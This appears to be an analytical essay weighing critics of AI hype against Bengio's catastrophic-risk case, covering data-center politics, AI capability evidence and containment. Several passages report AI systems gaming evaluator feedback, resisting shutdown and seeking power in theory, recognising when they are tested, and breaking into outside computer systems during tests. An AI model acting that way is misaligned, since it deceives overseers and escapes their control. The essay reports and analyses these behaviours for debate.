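Some people who share her politics think calling AI overrated is a mistake. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer define hype as a promise that a tool can do something it can't. That makes exposing hype a technical exercise, and they think the important questions are about what powerful people are trying to do. They argue that if all the hype vanished overnight, hardly any problems would be solved.

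Their example is the State Department's "Catch and Revoke" program, which uses AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of foreigners whose speech the government dislikes. The program will certainly flag some of the wrong people. But if officials want more deportations and less dissent, false matches help them, because students who can't predict whom the system will flag have good reason to keep quiet. The program's managers may therefore not want to fix the errors that critics point out.

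Blix and Glimmer make a similar argument about wages. They think AI companies advertise to investors and employers, while workers hear the advertising as a threat. A machine that does a worse job than the worker can still make her replaceable if it is cheap enough. They compare this to IKEA furniture and fast fashion, which took over much of the market by selling lower-quality goods at much lower prices.

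McMillan Cottom had already made much of this argument in March 2025, when she wrote that "mid tech's best innovation is a threat." She and Blix and Glimmer disagree about what would happen without people like Musk. She thinks that in a better political world, mid tech would find its niche and most people would forget the grand promises. Blix and Glimmer expect cheap, mediocre AI to spread through ordinary competition, whoever is in office. Her own account of online courses arguably supports their view, since universities got rid of experts long before DOGE existed.

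I think the technical question still matters, though Blix and Glimmer come close to saying it hardly does. A threat to replace someone works only if she believes it. A union that knows the software can't do its members' jobs can call the employer's bluff, and one that is wrong about this will lose the strike. Blix and Glimmer themselves rely on the technical claim that language models are by design unable to distinguish truth from nonsense.

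The two camps overlap. The sociologist Alex Hanna, whom McMillan Cottom quoted in a June 2026 column, is a leading critic of AI hype. Hayes (2026), in *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*, quotes Hanna calling AI "a cudgel against the working class," a description that would also fit Blix and Glimmer's argument.

### Data centers and the inevitability thesis

In that June column, about data centers, McMillan Cottom focused more on political power than on how good chatbots are. She cited a Gallup figure of 71% for public opposition, along with moratoriums on construction, as evidence against the inevitability thesis, the claim that AI will be adopted whatever the public wants and that opposing it is therefore pointless. CITAP's 2025 statement had rejected the same idea in general terms. McMillan Cottom advised Democrats to treat the opposition as an opportunity.

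The inevitability thesis can become true because people believe it. If everyone in a town thinks the data center is coming anyway, nobody will go to the council meeting to oppose it, and it will be built. One town's victory therefore matters to other towns, because it shows them that they could win too.

Some evidence for this already existed when she wrote. Towns had stopped dozens of projects, according to vanden Heuvel (2026), and in April voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed the country's first referendum against data centers. Maine's legislature approved the first statewide ban the same month, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it. That June, the writer Astra Taylor said in The New Republic's *How Opposing Data Centers Can Save Democracy* that she also saw a huge opportunity for the party.

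People can oppose a data center without opposing AI, though. *Big Tech Is Building a New Feudalism* (Hightower, 2026) lists complaints that include lost farmland, strained water supplies and electric grids, and the constant drone of cooling systems. Someone could object to all of these and still use a chatbot every day, and a company that loses in one county can build in another. A local ban shows that the public has some say in where data centers go. Whether it also changes how employers and governments use AI depends on how many places pass similar bans.

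Over the summer McMillan Cottom's interests widened further. Hightower, a populist columnist who promotes her series on battling Big Tech, passes on her reading list, which includes *The Nerd Reich*, *Technofeudalism*, *End Times Fascism* and Pope Leo's encyclical on AI. The list is about who rules rather than whether AI works. This largely answers Blix and Glimmer, but it leaves open how much she still needs the claim that AI is mid, since Hightower shares her politics and takes it for granted that billionaires want to replace workers with "super-intelligent bots."

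### The midterms

Her advice to Democrats got a test of sorts in November 2026, when the party won both houses of Congress by wide margins. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reported the next morning that voters had also passed more than 30 ballot measures restricting data centers. By a slightly later count in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), 40 of 41 local measures across ten states went against the industry. These results are very one-sided, but such measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry, so they don't show how the average county would vote.

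According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-center capacity. That is a serious problem for the strong version of the inevitability thesis, although moratoriums can delay construction without preventing it.

It is much less certain whether the issue won Democrats any seats. Hashim thinks AI didn't decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, but The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories at least partly to Democrats' use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. People can call many issues major in the same poll, though, and the figure doesn't show which party benefited or whether anyone switched.

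In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) take a position in between. They think few people voted on AI alone, but that it was probably connected to issues that did matter, such as the economy, corruption and the sense that government serves the wealthy. This is closest to McMillan Cottom's view of AI as one more way for powerful people to get what they want. Showing that the issue won votes would require comparing candidates who campaigned against data centers with similar candidates who didn't, which is hard in a landslide because almost everyone in the winning party did well.

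Irwin and colleagues also expect the winners to split over what to do next. Very different kinds of Democrats won, with little consensus among them, and in Maine, a Democratic legislature and a Democratic governor had already disagreed about a ban.

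## Where they part from those who warn of catastrophic AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of modern AI, shares much of the columnists' worry about power. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), he names three kinds of catastrophe that very capable AI could bring: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, a concentration of power among strong ones, and a loss of control to rogue AIs. Fortune (2025) quotes him counting the destruction of democracies among catastrophic events. McMillan Cottom could accept most of that, but they differ over the loss of control, because it concerns what an AI system might do without anyone wanting it to.

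### The case for putting catastrophe first

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write that the leading companies are trying to build agents that plan and act on their own across almost every task a person can do. They argue that nobody knows how to set such an agent's goals so that it reliably avoids causing harm.

In goal misspecification, the developer rewards something close to what she wants, and the system learns to produce that instead. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, without making it more accurate. In goal misgeneralization, the system behaves as intended during training but has learned a different goal. Researchers trained an agent in a game to collect a coin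 that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, a problem that tests with the coin in its usual place could not have revealed.

The argument's next step is that an agent with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running and has more resources, so it may resist being switched off and try to gain power even if nobody programmed it to. Greater ability makes this worse because the agent can find more ways to follow its instructions literally while defeating their purpose.

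Bengio thinks some of these failures would be permanent. If AIs used their hacking skills to copy themselves onto many computers, he said in a World Economic Forum podcast, "We could not just pull the plug." This is the best reason for putting catastrophic risks first. When an employer uses a bad hiring tool or a company's chatbot gives away accounts, people can discover the damage, sue, strike or vote for someone else. The remedies Tufekci and McMillan Cottom favor all depend on people still being able to use them after the mistake.

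Bengio and colleagues admit that it is very hard to say how likely any of this is. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which people should proceed carefully when a risk is extremely severe and its probability is unknown. They also cite surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10%. These are opinions about something that has never happened, so they are weak evidence for any particular number. But a critic who wants to ignore the risk needs some reason to think the probability is tiny, beyond the fact that the risk is speculative.

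The suspicion that apocalyptic talk is marketing fits Bengio poorly, because he wants companies to stop racing to build the product they are selling. He proposes a "Scientist AI" that would estimate probabilities and block dangerous actions without pursuing goals of its own. He does have something at stake, since Canada and Germany awarded 300 million Canadian dollars in September 2026 to LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026).

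### How capable is AI?

Bengio's argument depends on AI continuing to get more capable. The two columnists have disagreed on this from the start. In December 2022, within days of each other, both described ChatGPT's essays as competent, but Tufekci expected them to disrupt how schools teach, while McMillan Cottom expected such tools to under-deliver.

Usage figures support Tufekci's view. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and Americans had taken up AI faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. These figures alone don't refute McMillan Cottom, since hundreds of millions of people could be using AI for mundane tasks such as planning meals.

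Test scores are harder for her to explain. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, points in *Are large language models worth it?* (2025) to a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The best models answered 55% correctly when researchers presented the test at a 2024 conference and 92% about a year later, so the error rate fell by a factor of nearly six. He adds that a good exam for people may be a poor one for models, and that this one is weak evidence of how well models do graduate-level work in general.

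The evidence from mathematics is stronger. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, leading systems in 2025 reached gold-medal level on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top contest for high school students.

That result fits Tufekci's exception for verifiable domains well, because people or software can check a mathematical argument step by step. It is also hard to describe as "mid." McMillan Cottom could reply that a medal in mathematics does not help a patient without a doctor, and she would be right, but "mid" would then describe what ordinary people get from the technology, not what it can do.

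AI research is a harder case for Tufekci's argument, because the same report found that models made progress during 2025 on abilities needed to automate that research.

Part of that work is coding, which Tufekci already counts as an exception. But choosing a promising experiment takes judgment, and no program can check whether the choice is right when the researcher makes it. Researchers can usually score the results afterwards, so she might still count the choice as verifiable. But then the category would be very large, because it would include any job in which results eventually come in, such as investing, advertising and a good deal of medicine.

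Other evidence supports Tufekci's warning about unreliable AI, such as a customer service agent that handles a simple request correctly only most of the time. The *International AI Safety Report* found that, as of February 2026, leading systems still struggled with some tasks that look simple, such as counting the objects in an image or recovering from a basic mistake partway through a long job. Developers could reduce the failure rate, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

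The effects at work were also smaller than the test scores might suggest. In most of the workplace experiments the report reviews, AI raised productivity on particular tasks by 15% to 30%. National studies of Denmark and the United States found no clear link between AI and overall employment. These findings support McMillan Cottom's view of AI as a modest improvement, although the studies tested older models, and a productivity gain of that size would be large if it spread to most jobs.

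Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge AI by the best work it can do or the worst it is likely to do. Tufekci and McMillan Cottom write about employers, patients and customers, who mostly need even its worst work to be good. Anyone who can try many times and keep the best result needs only its best work to be good.

A tool that usually fails can still be useful to a hacker, though a surgeon who failed as often would be dangerous. Carlini describes a benchmark of about a thousand programs with known security flaws. The best model found 13% of the flaws when the benchmark came out, and a later one found 66% when allowed thirty tries at each. He considers thirty tries a fair test because an attacker can easily tell whether an attack has worked. If a hypothetical tool succeeds on one try in twenty and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in thirty tries is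 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

Breaking into computers is therefore a verifiable domain, and so is at least part of AI research. Tufekci uses the idea of verifiable domains to show where AI will disappoint employers, but these two are also among the abilities that worry Bengio most. An AI could be too unreliable to teach fourth grade and still be very good at the things that would make it dangerous.

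### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." *Big bang, low bar*, a philosophical reply, takes the editorial as typical of critics who want to push the question into the distant future. The editorial assumes that attention is limited, so people who fear extinction will worry less about biased software or lost jobs.

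Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for such distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first and third used American participants, and the second was half American and half British. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of *The New York Times*. One group read five items about AI as an existential threat, another about immediate harms, and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes or, in the later studies, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

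If the distraction theory were right, people who read about extinction would have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows how far their ratings moved. The p-values are adjusted for the study's many hypotheses, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as unlikely to be chance.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
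| AI's capability to cause them | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes was in the direction the theory predicts. It just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and disappeared in the larger third study. The headlines did, as intended, raise ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 and 0.25 points on the five-point scale. In every group, people still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

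This is strong evidence against the idea that fear of extinction uses up an individual's concern, but much weaker evidence about institutions. Reading five headlines in one sitting is very different from following years of news coverage, and survey participants have no budget to divide. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as humanlike, makes the same distinction, noting that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Scholars who study power, as CITAP's do, care mostly about these institutional effects.

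The institutional claim needs its own evidence. A common version is that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then draw attention away from real harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates this into causal steps and finds a simpler explanation for the first, which is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the investment then led more people to worry about extinction.

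The events of 2026 don't look much like crowding out either. RTL Today reported that workers at major AI companies resigned that summer with warnings about threats to human life. In November, voters passed dozens of measures against data centers over complaints as local as noise and water. The two kinds of alarm clearly rose together, though nobody can know whether voters would have passed more measures without the warnings.

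People who want to prevent extinction may need to talk about present harms to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want more public engagement with AI policy, found that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilization. Concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health.

Carlini argues for working on both present and future harms. He compares AI to a coal plant with three groups at the gate: neighbors protesting against the soot, people protesting about climate change, and people who say pollution is fine. He thinks the first two groups should be allies. He wants people who are making models more capable to work on safety instead, and he doesn't want researchers to move from present harms to future ones. By his count, about 80% of the papers at a 2025 conference on language models were about making them better,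 and at most 20% were even loosely related to safety. He also reports that Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the skeptical book *AI Snake Oil*, now regrets writing that existential risk should not "detract" from more immediate harms.

Carlini discloses that he would gain financially if language models succeed. His argument works well for researchers, since a labor economist can't easily retrain to study rogue agents. It works less well for a newspaper columnist or a Senate committee, who have to choose what to discuss this week.

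The coal analogy also makes the alliance look easier than it is. Burning less coal reduces both soot and warming, but the remedies for different AI risks can conflict. Carlini gives the example of making every computer chip report its calculations to a government so that nobody could secretly train a dangerous model. Someone who expects human extinction might find this reasonable, but for Tufekci, who fears centralized surveillance, it would be part of the disaster. Carlini thinks such conflicts lie in the future, because so little has been done about any of the risks that almost any progress helps both sides.

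### Is the danger still speculative?

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 gave critics good reason to use the word "speculative." It judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, which it defined as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. It also found that models had become more likely to recognize when they were being tested, which makes reassuring test results harder to trust. Bengio, who chaired the report, told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year."

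Later in 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had entered other organizations' real computer systems during tests. Anthropic described its incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), and CNN and The Indian Express reported on Meta's and Google's. These incidents settle one part of the argument, because they show that AI systems can take harmful actions outside the laboratory that their developers didn't intend. They don't show that such actions could become impossible to reverse. The companies could investigate what had happened and publish it, so the incidents fall well short of the report's definition.

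The incidents also blur the line between present harms and catastrophic risk. A break-in at a real company is a present harm, and it is also what Bengio's theory predicts at an early stage. He told AFP in September that the central threat was agents' ability to get through cybersecurity barriers, and that shutting down a banking system would be very serious even if humanity survived. Tufekci, who has been asking governments since early 2025 to harden networks, would readily agree.

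### Can anyone contain it?

Tufekci argues that nobody can contain AI, largely by contrasting it with nuclear weapons. Bengio uses the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion, that AI, like nuclear weapons, calls for treaties and international institutions.

Her argument is well supported once a company has released a model's weights. Nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily than in a model that runs on the company's own computers. Once an open-weight model matches the best American ones, as DeepSeek's did in January 2025, a government has little chance of keeping that capability from others.

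The comparison with nuclear weapons supports Bengio more before a model is released. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes huge numbers of specialized chips. These chips are physical, expensive and hard to make, so they are the closest thing AI has to fissile material.

Supporters of chip export controls often defend them as a way to gain time. DeepSeek's success was embarrassing for anyone who had promised more, but it didn't refute that modest claim, because nobody knows how much sooner it would have come without the controls. It does suggest that the controls gain little time.

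How much a short delay helps depends on who uses it. Suppose a new model is excellent at finding security flaws. If banks and hospitals can use it for three months before criminals can download something as good, they can repair many of the flaws first. The same delay would help a school system little if it needs to redesign its assignments, and countries don't negotiate treaties that fast.

Companies can also slow themselves down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. This counts against the view that nobody can choose to hold back. But the effect may be tiny. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project (December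 2026) estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A delay at one company does little if its competitors carry on, which is why Bengio wants rules that bind all of them.

If dangerous models will spread whatever governments do, as Tufekci argues in her case against containment, and developers can't reliably control them, the world is in more trouble than Bengio thinks, because he expects treaties to help. Her answer would have to be preparation. The *International AI Safety Report* lists similar measures for absorbing shocks that other safeguards fail to prevent, including stronger critical infrastructure and better tools for detecting AI-generated content.
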